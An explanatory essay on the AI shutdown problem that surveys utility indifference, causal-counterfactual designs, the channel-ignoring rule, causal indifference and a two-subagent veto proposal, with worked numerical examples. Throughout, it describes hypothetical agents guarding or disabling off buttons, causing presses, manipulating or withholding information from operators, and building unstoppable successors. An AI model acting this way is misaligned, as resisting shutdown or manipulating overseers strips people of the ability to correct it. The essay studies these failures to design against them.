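# Shutdown indifference without causal counterfactuals: the candidate designs and what each gives up

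## The shutdown problem and what indifference is meant to achieve

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that stops when people press an off button, does nothing to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues some goal competently. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) posed the problem in a small formal model and left it open. The oldest proposed solution, utility indifference, is to give the agent a goal under which it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button, so that it has no reason to interfere. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, traces the idea to a technical report by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

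Most machines pose no shutdown problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no information about its off switch and no means of protecting it, so whether it runs depends only on what its operators want. The problem arises when an agent can work out what its shutdown button does and act on that knowledge. Such an agent might disable the shutdown code, block the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build a second agent that has no button.

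### Why an agent guards its off button

Most agents in this literature maximise expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each available action, the agent averages these numbers, weighting each outcome by how probable it would be after that action, and takes the action with the highest average. Words like "wants" and "prefers" are shorthand here. As Thornley points out, the agent only needs to act as if it had the goal.

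Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. It will make 100 if it runs all day and 20 if someone presses its shutdown button in the morning, and it puts the chance of a press at one half. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 paperclips. Bolting a steel cover over the button would use up time worth 5 paperclips but make a press impossible, which gives 95, so the agent bolts on the cover. It needs no survival instinct to do this, and the paperclips could be nearly anything else. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, observes that even the goal of bringing someone coffee implies avoiding shutdown. Soares and colleagues hold that almost any utility function has this consequence. Thornley claims it only for "many goals", which is enough to create the problem.

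Arbital explains that adding a shutdown routine to an agent's code without changing its goal fails if the agent can rewrite itself. The rest of the code still searches for ways to make paperclips, and if it correctly predicts how the routine will affect future paperclip production, it will identify deleting the routine as one of those ways.

The routine lacks reflective stability. The LessWrong entry *reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, given the chance to modify its own code or build a successor, it will only build something that thinks the same way in that respect. An agent that values only paperclips is stable in its goal, because a successor with another goal would make fewer paperclips. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility meets a fixed threshold, will approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building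 a maximiser, since a maximiser will probably meet the threshold too. Its design permits building a successor of the same kind but doesn't require it. This weaker property gives little assurance for an off button, because an agent that is only permitted to preserve its shutdown behaviour can lose it the next time it rewrites itself.

Soares and colleagues reject the use of penalties, which would subtract utility when an agent deceives its programmers, blocks the button, or builds agents without buttons. An agent with something to gain from misleading its programmers will look for ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Even if it finds none, the programmers will have built a system that searches for such ways. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They want a design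 in which the incentive never arises, and this is the main attraction of indifference.

### The five desiderata

Soares and colleagues work with two utility functions. U_N is the normal goal, the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and nobody should trust it completely (if it were certain to be right, there would be little need for a button). U_S is the shutdown goal, which ranks outcomes by how well the agent shuts down. In their model the agent takes one action, the programmers press the button or do not, the agent observes which, and then it takes a second and last action. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single utility function U that meets five requirements:

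1. After a press, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives it reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. In everything else, the agent maximises U_N.

The third matters because an agent that would gain from having its shutdown button pressed may be dangerous as well as useless. If it cannot reach the button, its best plan may be to do something harmful enough that the programmers press it.

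Requirements 4 and 5 can conflict. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery, and making the machines respond to the stop signal takes an extra day. A strict maximiser of U_N would skip that work, but requirement 4 obliges the agent to do it. There has to be some limit on how much U_N the agent gives up, because otherwise it could spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it is still able to stop. Soares and colleagues ask how much it should give up but don't settle the question.

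They also take U_S as given, which they admit is unrealistic. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the button, freezing every crane at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the structure would keep parts of the agent running for days. The work on indifference sets this difficulty aside and addresses only how the agent should switch from one goal to the other.

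### Joining the two goals

The simplest combination sets U equal to U_N when nobody presses the button and to U_S when somebody does. After a press only U_S counts, so the agent shuts down, which meets the first requirement. This definition also gives the agent a reason to keep its shutdown routine, or to write one if it has none, because shutting down after a press is now part of its goal.

The problem comes from how the two scales compare. Suppose the agent expects a U_N of 10 if the button stays up, and a fixed payoff c for shutting down properly if it is pressed. The chance of a press is 0.3, and the agent can leave it there, lower it to 0.1, or raise it to 0.9. Changing the chance distracts the agent from its work, which reduces U_N by 1 if it keeps running. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3c, lowering the chance is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, and raising it is worth 0.1 × 9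 + 0.9c.

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave alone | Block | Cause a press | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 2.7 | Block |
| c = 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leave alone |
| c = 20 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Cause a press |

An agent that cared only about U_S would behave identically in all three rows, since adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change how it ranks options. When U_S and U_N are combined in one formula, the constant determines whether the agent tries to prevent a button press or cause one. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that for any action that makes a press less likely, even one that otherwise lowers the agent's expected utility, there is a payoff after a press low enough that the agent takes the action. Likewise, for any such action that makes a press more likely, there is a payoff high enough that the agent takes it.

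With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone for any c between 5.5 and about 10.2. The range is this wide only because interfering with the button loses the agent 1 unit. If that loss falls to 0.1, the range narrows to between 9.55 and about 10.02, and as the loss approaches zero, the range closes on 10, which is what the agent expects from carrying on. A programmer who knew that figure could set c to match it, but a fixed c can stop working when the agent's prospects change. Suppose c stays at 10. If the agent wins a lottery that raises its prospects under U_N from 10 to 50, blocking the button is worth 45.1 and leaving it alone is worth 38. If its prospects instead fall to 4, causing a press is worth 9.3 and leaving the button alone is worth 5.8.

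An agent is indifferent to shutdown if, at every point where it could affect the button, it gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. Armstrong's method for achieving this uses a correcting term that changes with the agent's expectations, but the term has its own problems.

The post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* states the demand in terms of behaviour. The agent should turn down chances to spend resources on getting the button pressed or on keeping it unpressed. It should still spend resources on getting better outcomes among those where the button is pressed, and among those where it isn't. The agent is unconcerned only about which of these two groups the outcome falls in. The post notes that this behaviour fits both indifference and a lack of preference. Thornley separates the two by the effect of a small improvement. If an agent is indifferent between two options, even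 a slight improvement to one makes the agent prefer it, whereas if the agent lacks a preference, a slight improvement may change nothing.

### Shutdownability and corrigibility

Thornley calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, is a broader requirement. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems or changes itself.

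Indifference supplies only part of corrigibility. If a wire behind the shutdown button comes loose, indifference gives the agent no reason to fix it or tell anyone. A commenter on the Arbital entry argues that the reason for studying corrigibility was the intuition that it should follow from a kind of intellectual humility, which nobody yet knows how to model. On this view, indifference treats some symptoms of the missing humility without addressing the cause. This seems right about corrigibility in general. Soares and colleagues would ideally want an agent that understands it may be flawed, but nobody could formalise such an agent, so they chose the button, which fits into a three-step model. They say they do not expect to fit real systems with such buttons. The exercise is useful because a few lines of arithmetic can often show whether a proposal removes the incentive to interfere with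 the button.

### Conditioning and intervention

To balance the two cases, the agent has to estimate what each is worth. It can do this in two ways, which give different answers whenever the button press has causes that matter to the agent.

In a building where the alarm rings exactly when there is a fire, the probability of fire is 0.1. If someone learns that the alarm is silent, the probability drops to 0. This is conditioning, which means treating a fact as evidence and drawing every conclusion it supports, including conclusions about its causes. If the same person instead cuts the alarm's wire, without any evidence about whether there is a fire, the alarm is also silent, but the probability of fire is still 0.1. Cutting the wire is an intervention. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(fire | silent) = 0 while P(fire | do(silent)) = 0.1.

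The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains how to model an intervention. A causal model has an equation for each quantity, showing how its causes determine it. Intervening on a quantity means replacing its equation with a chosen value and recomputing the model. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, where the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the gas knob at 3, setting the flame to 1 by intervention makes the meat come out rare. The knob stays at 3 because an intervention changes a quantity's effects but not its causes. Philosophers call a supposition of this kind a causal counterfactual.

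An off button is like the alarm in that people press it for reasons. Suppose the operators press it exactly when the agent's project has gone wrong, which happens with probability 0.1, and that U_N is 10 for a project on course and 0 for a failed one. If the agent learns that nobody has pressed the button, it can infer that the project is on course, so the expected U_N conditional on no press is 10. Intervening to keep the button unpressed provides no information about the project, so the expected U_N under the intervention is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The two values differ by 1 because only conditioning treats the unpressed button as evidence that the project is on course.

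### Taylor's question

Soares and colleagues based their version of indifference on conditioning on whether the shutdown button is pressed, and found that this rewards an agent for manipulating what a press is evidence of. They suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but left the idea to later work. According to Arbital, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor took up the idea and proposed replacing the conditioning with Pearl's do() operator.

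Taylor then criticized this solution in *Two Problems with Causal-Counterfactual Utility Indifference*, a May 2016 post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed in its June newsletter (MIRI, 2016). She argued that an agent that plans by intervention will accept bad bets about the button and will have reason to stop people from resisting it by other means if the button fails. She attributed both problems to the agent's distorted picture of how the button press correlates with what the humans around it intend and do.

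That diagnosis led Taylor to ask whether an agent could be indifferent to its off button without relying on a causal counterfactual, or on a rare chance event that imitates one. She thought such a design would be better, but wrote that she was quite unsure whether one exists.

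## Indifference by intervention, and how a rare event imitates it

Armstrong's original design makes an agent indifferent to a chance event and then lets that event control the off switch. Taylor later used a similar device to show how intervening on the button affects an agent's plans.

### Armstrong's chance event

In a 2010 technical report, Armstrong imagines someone in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. He wanted to remove the AI's reason for seizing the detonator, or controlling the person holding it, without needing to understand the rest of its goal. He connects the button to the explosives through a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement. Pressing the button triggers the measurement. A result of 1, which is nearly certain, sets off the explosives, and a result of 0 does nothing. The programmers then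 adjust the AI's utility function so that the two results are worth the same to it.

Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* describes an AI that has decided to defect and can either ignore the human observer or take control of the observer first. Ignoring the observer leaves a 1% chance that the plan fails for unrelated reasons. Taking control complicates the plan and raises this to 2%. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure and destruction are worth 0, and the measurement gives 1 with probability 0.99. Ignoring the observer is then worth 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99, and taking control is worth 98. If the programmers make destruction count as much as success, ignoring the observer is worth 99. A defecting AI now leaves the observer alone, and the explosives destroy it about 98% of the time. The design doesn't discourage defection itself, since the AI still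 cooperates only if cooperation is worth more than 99.

A realistic AI faces far more outcomes than this. Armstrong's general formula groups together the possible worlds that have the same history up to the measurement. In each group, let U(E1) be the average utility of the worlds where X = 1, and U(E0) the average where X = 0. The new utility v equals the old utility u wherever X = 0. Wherever X = 1,

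v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The average of v over the X = 1 worlds is therefore U(E0), the same as over the X = 0 worlds. Armstrong proves that the probability of X = 1 does not affect the agent's decisions before the measurement.

His first attempt applied a single correction to all the X = 1 worlds, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in it. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, two with X = 0 that are worth 2 and 0, and two with X = 1 that are both worth 0. The X = 0 worlds average 1 and the X = 1 worlds average 0, so the correction adds 1 to each X = 1 world. If the agent then learns something that rules out the second world in each pair, the remaining X = 0 world is worth 2 and the remaining X = 1 world is worth 1, so the agent is no longer indifferent. Grouping worlds by history prevents this, because whatever the agent learns before the measurement rules out either a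 whole group or none of it.

The grouping also answers an objection from a commenter on the post. Suppose a lottery ticket loses 1 with probability 0.99 and wins 99 with probability 0.01, so its average value is 0. The commenter proposed that an agent indifferent to dying could buy the ticket and arrange its own death if it lost. It would then survive only in worlds where it had won, and indifference would make death worth 99 too. Armstrong replied that the agent can only trigger the measurement, and by then it has already lost the lottery. The worlds where X = 1 and X = 0 share that loss, so both are worth −1 and the scheme is worth 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0. The scheme would work only if the measurement's result depended on the lottery, but nothing the agent can arrange affects the result of a quantum measurement.

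Armstrong also prefers a quantum measurement because the agent can't predict its result. If the agent could work out in advance that X = 0 was impossible, the correction would require averaging utility over worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero.

Another commenter observed that the adjusted agent acts as if it were certain that the measurement will give 0, and Armstrong agreed. His later posts on what he called thermodynamic miracles achieve this effect more directly. In those posts the rare event is a random physical fluctuation that overwrites a signal. The agent's utility is a constant C if the event does not occur and an ordinary utility u if it does, so its expected utility is

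P(no event) × C + P(event) × u.

The agent cannot affect the first term or the probability of the event, so it chooses as though the event were certain, however improbable it is. The 2010 device is similar, but its formula matches the average value of the two results, whereas the later one makes everything outside the rare event equally good. The later posts also have a different purpose, which is to make an agent act on a false belief without switching it to a second goal. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this "effective disbelief" and distinguishes it from the seamless replacement of one reward function by another, which is closer to what an off button needs.

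### Taylor's three-sided die

Taylor's construction has one goal and one rare event for each of the button's two positions. Someone can press the button only at a fixed time t. A three-sided die X lands on a with a very small probability ε, on b with the same probability, and on a blank side the rest of the time. If it lands on a, a hidden mechanism holds the button up, however hard anyone pushes. If it lands on b, another mechanism pulls the button down. If it lands on the blank side, the button responds to physical force as usual. The agent can see the button but not the die.

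The agent's utility is

U = q[X=a]U_N + (1−q)[X=b]U_S,

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that the programmers choose. When the die lands on its blank side, both brackets are 0, so the agent places no value on almost everything that will actually happen. Since a and b each have probability ε, the expected utility is

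ε × (q × E[U_N | X=a] + (1−q) × E[U_S | X=b]).

Nothing influences the die, and the die influences the world only through the button. Learning that X = a therefore reveals that the button is up and nothing about why people might have wanted to press it. This is exactly what an intervention does, so E[U_N | X=a] equals E[U_N | do(no press)], and likewise for b and do(press). The agent maximises

q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1−q) × E[U_S | do(press)].

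The factor ε drops out because multiplying every option's value by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best. But ε has to be greater than zero, or every option would be worth zero.

The earlier example illustrates the equivalence. A project is worth 10 unless it fails, which happens with probability 0.1 and makes the operators press the button. If ε is 0.001, the die lands on a in about 1,000 of a million runs. The project is on course in about 900 of these, so the average U_N is 9, the same as under intervention. Across all the runs in which the button stays up for any reason, the average is 9.999, because in nearly all of them the operators had no reason to press it. A randomised drug trial works in the same way, because assigning the drug by chance breaks the link between taking it and the reasons for taking it.

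The agent has no reason to push the button or guard it, because doing so makes no difference in the only cases it cares about. This also removes the difficulty of setting a payoff for shutting down. In the earlier example, interfering with the button reduced U_N from 10 to 9, and a proper shutdown was worth c. With q at one half, leaving the button alone is now worth 5 + c/2 and interfering is worth 4.5 + c/2, so the agent leaves it alone for every value of c.

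Until time t, the agent works towards a weighted average of U_N and U_S. At t it sees the button. If the button is up, either the die landed on a, or it landed blank and nobody pressed the button. Only the first possibility counts in the agent's utility, so it pursues U_N as if the mechanism had held the button up. If the button is down, it pursues U_S as if the mechanism had pulled it down.

Taylor notes that before t the agent will gather resources and postpone important decisions, because it will soon learn which goal it has to serve. Suppose it can commit its materials to a factory, worth 10 under U_N and 0 under U_S, or to an orderly wind-down, worth 0 under U_N and 10 under U_S. With q at one half, either commitment has an expected value of 5, while keeping the materials uncommitted is worth 9 under either goal.

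The choice of q determines how well the agent prepares. In this example it waits for any q between 0.1 and 0.9. Above 0.9 it commits to the factory and has nothing set aside for shutting down if the button is pressed later. Taylor says that q very close to 1 recovers a variant of ordinary utility indifference, in which the agent plans almost entirely for the case where nobody presses the button. It still switches to U_S after a press, because only the U_S term can matter by then, and any positive weight on it is enough.

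*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) applies the rare-event device beyond off buttons, to a system that answers questions and might use its answers to manipulate the people who read them. With a small probability, an erasure event hides the answer from people, and an automated system grades it instead. The reward is R′ = I_E × R, where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is therefore zero whenever people see the answer, so the system can't increase it by influencing their reactions.

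*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) modifies this design so that erasures happen only in the planning world, the model the system uses to work out its answer. An off button's failure can likewise be either physical or confined to planning. If a physical die determines whether the button fails, the agent can estimate the effect of an intervention from ordinary probabilities, but the button really will fail with probability ε when someone pushes it. Intervening only in the agent's planning leaves the button working, but the agent then needs a causal model good enough to predict the intervention's effects.

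### Ignoring one channel

The programmers could also set q to match how often people actually press the button. Taylor describes this as making q equal to the probability of a press, but she presumably meant the probability that the button stays up, since q multiplies U_N. That probability depends on what the agent does, which in turn depends on q, so q and the agent's behavior have to be found together.

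Olah proposed a rule of this kind, and Taylor formalised it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The rule is meant to let an agent pursue a good outcome while ignoring any effect its actions have through one chosen channel. In the post's first example, an agent wants a high reward signal but ignores any effect it has through the source code of the program that calculates the reward, so it has no reason to rewrite that program.

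Let A be the agent's action, B the blocked quantity and C the outcome. The rule uses two probability distributions over actions, d for what the agent actually does and d′ for an alternative it is considering. The score of the alternative is

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The symbol ~ means "drawn from". To calculate the score, we draw an action A from the agent's actual behaviour and find the button state it leads to. We then draw A′ from the alternative, set the button to that state, and work out the outcome. The alternative's effect on the button doesn't count towards its score, because the agent's actual behaviour determines the button's state. A distribution d is optimal if no alternative d′ scores higher than d itself.

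This makes the solution a fixed point. The agent's behaviour determines how likely a press is, this probability determines which behaviour scores best, and that behaviour has to be the one the agent started with. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that equilibria exist in game theory, guarantees at least one such fixed point. Software that finds Nash equilibria can compute one.

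The post illustrates the rule with a game in which the agent chooses one of four actions. U is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and it rewards shutting down if somebody does.

| Action | What it does to the button | Value with the button held up | Value with the button held down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down at once | Stays up | 0 | 10 |
| 2. Press the button, then shut down | Goes down | 0 | 5 |
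| 3. Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 10 | 0 |
| 4. Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Stays up | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. If the agent always shuts down at once, the button stays up, and with the button up it would score more by making 10 paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and with the button down it would score more by shutting down at once. If it destroys the button, the button stays up, and it makes 9 paperclips when it could have made 10. If it presses the button itself, the button is down, and it would have scored more by shutting down at once than by spending time on the press.

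The solution has to be a mixture. Let p be the probability of a press. The four actions score 10p, 5p, 10(1−p) and 9(1−p). Action 1 beats action 2 when p is above 0, and action 3 beats action 4 when p is below 1, so the agent never presses or destroys the button. It will mix actions 1 and 3 only if they score the same, which requires 10p = 10(1−p), or p = 0.5. In this mixture a press happens exactly when the agent chooses action 3, so it must choose each of the two actions half the time.

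The rule gives the mixture a score of 5. The mixture's actual utility is 0, because the button is up whenever the agent shuts down and is down whenever it makes paperclips. Action 4 would have yielded an actual utility of 9, and action 2 would have yielded 5. The rule rejects both because it evaluates actions as if the button's state were independent of them.

The post also considers a game of ten steps, at each of which the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy it. People press the button after the eighth paperclip. After a press, utility is the number of steps the agent has spent shut down. The post proposes making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, and then shutting down, which scores 5. This isn't optimal, because the agent can watch the button. Making eight paperclips, then shutting down if it sees a press and making two more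 if it doesn't, scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The agent should instead choose at random between two courses. With probability 5/9 it makes paperclips until it sees a press, and with probability 4/9 it shuts down immediately. The chance of a press is then also 5/9, and both courses score about 5.6.

Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests a simpler rule that needs no fixed point. It cuts the link from the action to the button and gives the button a fixed probability of being pressed, based on a separate, unoptimised distribution over actions. Taylor replied that this probability may be unrealistic. If the separate distribution consists of random actions, people may never have reason to press the button, so the agent will be confident that they won't and will devote no resources to checking whether they have. Basing the probability on the agent's own behaviour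 keeps it accurate.

### Causal indifference and successors

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) puts Taylor's proposal into a general model of shutdown. The agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again. The model separates the agent's decision to obey from shutdown itself, which happens only if all the agent's subagents stop as well. An agent that has built an unstoppable subagent can therefore try to obey and fail.

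Their Algorithm 2, causal indifference, chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)],

where a press stands for the human's request. This is Taylor's formula with q at one half, since doubling both terms doesn't change the ranking. They set U_S to 0 if everything shuts down and to −k if anything keeps running, so k determines how much a failed shutdown counts against U_N.

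The second term gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. Suppose the agent from the previous section, which is writing control software for heavy machinery, gets a U_N of 10 if it leaves out the stop signal and 9 if it includes it. Without the signal, the machines keep running after a press, so leaving it out scores 10 − k. The agent therefore includes the signal whenever k is greater than 1. The same calculation applies to a successor or subagent that would ignore the button, because U_S counts it as still running.

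The real chance of a press doesn't affect this calculation. If people press the button once in a million runs, an agent that weighted the penalty by that probability would include the stop signal only for k above about a million. The causally indifferent agent always gives the press its full weight. It can't reduce that weight by making a press less likely, so it can improve the second term only by being ready to stop.

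Proposition 17 gives conditions under which causal indifference produces an agent that is "shutdown instructable", Carey and Everitt's term for one that obeys shutdown requests while leaving its overseer able to make them well:

1. For every sufficiently large k, any policy that is optimal under Algorithm 2 keeps the human vigilant and is cautious. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse, by the human's own values, than stopping it. A cautious agent is one that people can always stop without being left worse off than a neutral baseline.
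2. At least one obedient policy exists, meaning one that is certain to shut everything down under do(press).

If both hold, then for some k the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable policy. The proof uses a penalty k large enough to outweigh any gain from disobedience. Suppose the best disobedient policy scores 100 more under U_N than the best obedient one, and every disobedient policy has at least a 0.05 chance of failing to shut down after a press. Disobedience then gains at most 100 and loses at least 0.05k, so any k above 2,000 makes every disobedient policy worse than the best obedient one. A large enough k always exists because the model has finitely many policies.

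A large k gives the agent reason to devote a lot of resources to removing very small chances of a failed shutdown, which is the excess that Soares and colleagues worried about. The proposition guarantees that some k works but doesn't show how to choose one that keeps the agent useful.

The second condition is much weaker than its counterpart for ordinary utility indifference. In Carey and Everitt's analysis, a utility-indifferent agent chooses its first action to maximise U_N given that no press occurs. In the machinery example it compares 10 with 9 and leaves out the stop signal. Their Proposition 16 must therefore assume that every first action the agent might choose still leaves it able to obey. Causal indifference needs only one obedient policy to exist, because the penalty gives the agent a reason to find it. The intervention also removes the need to assume that both a press and no press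 have some real chance of occurring.

The first condition matters most. Algorithm 2 includes nothing about what the human knows, so it gives the agent no reason to keep the human informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which the agent manipulates its overseer and then obeys the resulting instruction.

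## Where the intervention misleads the agent, and attempts to repair it

In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the operator is equally likely to want the agent shut down or kept running. The operator asks for shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask. Manipulation also earns extra reward under U_N, and a causally indifferent agent will choose it for any gain above zero. The agent then obeys whatever instruction it gets, so it keeps running when a manipulated operator wants it to stop but doesn't say so, which is worth −4 to the operator. The operator's average payoff is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent always shut down.

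The agent doesn't manipulate the operator to avoid a press, because do(press) and do(no press) both fix the operator's decision in advance, so a plan's effect on that decision doesn't change the plan's score. For the same reason, the agent doesn't keep the operator informed. If writing an honest progress report lowers U_N by 0.1, nothing under either intervention offsets that loss, so the agent doesn't write the report.

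Carey and Everitt find that ordinary utility indifference, which uses conditioning, gives the same policy in this model. The fault therefore seems to lie in indifference itself, since an agent that gains nothing from a button press also gains nothing from the operator deciding well. The next three faults arise because an intervention discards evidence about why people press the button.

### Bad bets

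Suppose a human is walking towards the button, and a press is 99% likely. Someone offers the agent a bet that wins 2 units if there is no press and loses 1 if there is. Assume a unit counts equally under U_N and U_S. With q at one half, the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5. The real expected value is 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.97. If the agent takes a hundred such bets, it will lose about 97 units, although its formula predicts a gain of 50.

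The agent may know that a press is 99% likely, but in Taylor's construction it values only the rare runs in which the die controls the button, and in those runs it makes no difference that someone is walking over. The agent loses the bet in nearly every run, but it places no value on the runs where it loses. Experience won't correct this, because each lost bet only gives the agent more evidence about when people press, and it already had enough evidence to refuse the bet.

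Setting q to match how often people press the button doesn't help. If they press it in 1% of runs, q is 0.99, and the agent values the same bet at 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1 = +1.97. This q is right on average over all runs, but it stays at 0.99 even when somebody is walking to the button. Taylor notes that her two problems affect both this version of the design and utility indifference.

The agent will even accept a losing bet. Suppose a bet wins 2 if the human pushes the button and the button stays up, and loses 1 otherwise. A working button goes down when pushed, so the bet always loses unless the die happens to intervene. Under do(no press), though, the human still pushes 99% of the time and the button stays up, so the bet is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1 = 1.97. Under do(press), it is worth −1. With q at one half, the agent values the bet at about +0.49 and accepts. Anyone with ordinary beliefs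 can profit from offering such bets. A later proof shows that an indifferent agent has to accept some bad bets, but these needn't include a bet that loses whether or not there is a press.

### Preventing resistance

Taylor credits Yudkowsky with noticing the second problem. Holding the button up by intervention does not stop people from wanting to press it. The agent therefore plans for cases in which people push the button, find that it doesn't move, and try to stop the agent some other way (Taylor's example is bombs).

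Suppose people try to press the button with probability 0.3, and destroy the agent if the button fails. U_N is 10 if the agent keeps running and 0 if they destroy it. Under do(no press), the agent expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If it can persuade people beforehand to give up after a failed press, and doing so lowers U_N by 1, it expects 10 − 1 = 9, so it persuades them.

In reality the button works, so people don't need bombs. With a physical die and ε = 0.001, people push the button while the die is holding it up in only about 0.0003 of runs. An agent that used the real probabilities would have only 0.003 units at stake, and wouldn't spend 1 unit to protect them. But the intervention makes the agent plan as if every attempt to press the button will fail.

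The button rarely fails, but the agent can't see how the die has landed, so it has to prepare for failure by manipulating people in every run. An agent that does nothing to its off button can still spend its time making sure that people won't oppose it in other ways.

The programmers could instruct people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic. People who press an off button and see nothing happen have a very good reason to try something else, and the fix works only if the agent expects them not to.

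Taylor discusses only U_N, but U_S seems to create a similar incentive. Under do(press), the button goes down even when everyone is content with the agent, and some of those people will try to restart the agent. If U_S rewards staying off, the agent has a reason to stop them.

### Ignored warning signs

A commenter on Taylor's post about the channel rule used a small game to show that the rule ignores evidence that the button will be pressed. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and each is otherwise worthless.

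The agent should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. But the channel rule scores each policy as if the button's state were independent of the coin the agent has just seen. The chance of a press is one half whatever the agent does, so the score is ½ × (3 × P(paperclip) + 2 × P(staple)).

| Policy | Score under the rule | Real expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
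| Always a staple | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 1.25 | 0 |

The agent always makes paperclips, even after seeing tails, when a paperclip is certain to be worthless. If both objects were worth the same, all four policies would tie, and the rule would permit the policy that is always wrong as well as the best one.

Another participant replied that the rule was meant to do this. The coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the designers wanted the agent to ignore effects through the button. The commenter agreed but said the example shows a further requirement is needed, that an agent should be able to react to events correlated with the button without trying to influence the button. If it sees signs that people are about to shut it down, it could infer that its goal is probably wrong and begin a safe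 shutdown before it does more damage. According to the commenter, Taylor had mentioned a version that does this but is not reflectively consistent. If no robust version is possible, the commenter wanted that shown.

The reply is right about the rule, but the agent still does worse by ignoring the sign. In the earlier choice between a factory and an orderly wind-down, keeping the materials uncommitted is worth 9 whichever goal applies. When a press is 99% likely, starting the wind-down is worth 9.9 in expectation. The causally indifferent agent with q at one half values the wind-down at 5, so it keeps the materials uncommitted and loses 0.9 in expected value.

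This is the same error as accepting a bad bet, but the agent can make it without being offered one. Whenever the agent chooses what to build or prepare, it is in effect betting on whether the button will be pressed, using the wrong odds.

### Two subagents with a veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) keeps the intervention but gives the two goals to separate subagents instead of adding them together. One subagent maximises U_N under do(no press), and the other maximises U_S under do(press). Both take account of whatever the agent has observed. At each step they must agree on an action, and if either vetoes it, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents can negotiate and make binding contracts.

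Each subagent acts as if it were certain whether the button will be pressed, which makes a bargain easy. The U_N subagent promises to give up all control if the button is pressed, and the U_S subagent promises to give up all control if it isn't. Each expects to gain control without giving anything up. Once the button's state is known, one of them controls the agent completely, so the agent pursues U_S after a press and U_N otherwise.

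Before that, the veto protects the agent's ability to shut down. In the earlier example of the agent that writes control software for heavy machinery, suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 under both goals. Software without a stop signal is worth 10 under U_N and −k under U_S, and software with one is worth 9 under U_N and 0.1 under U_S. An agent that adds the two values leaves out the stop signal whenever k is below 0.9. The U_S subagent vetoes leaving it out for any k above zero, because doing nothing would be better under U_S, so the programmers no longer need to make k large. It also vetoes building a successor that cares only about U_N, if that successor would do worse than the default under U_S.

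Wentworth and Lorell are less confident that the agent won't manipulate the button. A commenter described three equally likely scenarios. Somebody presses the button in the first and nobody does in the second, and U_N and U_S are 0 in both. In the third, the agent gains control of the button, U_N is 6 and U_S is −6. If the subagents agree to press the button in the third scenario, U_N averages 0 over the scenarios without a press, and U_S averages −3 over those with one. If they agree to leave it unpressed, the averages rise to 3 and 0, so both subagents appear to gain from manipulating the button.

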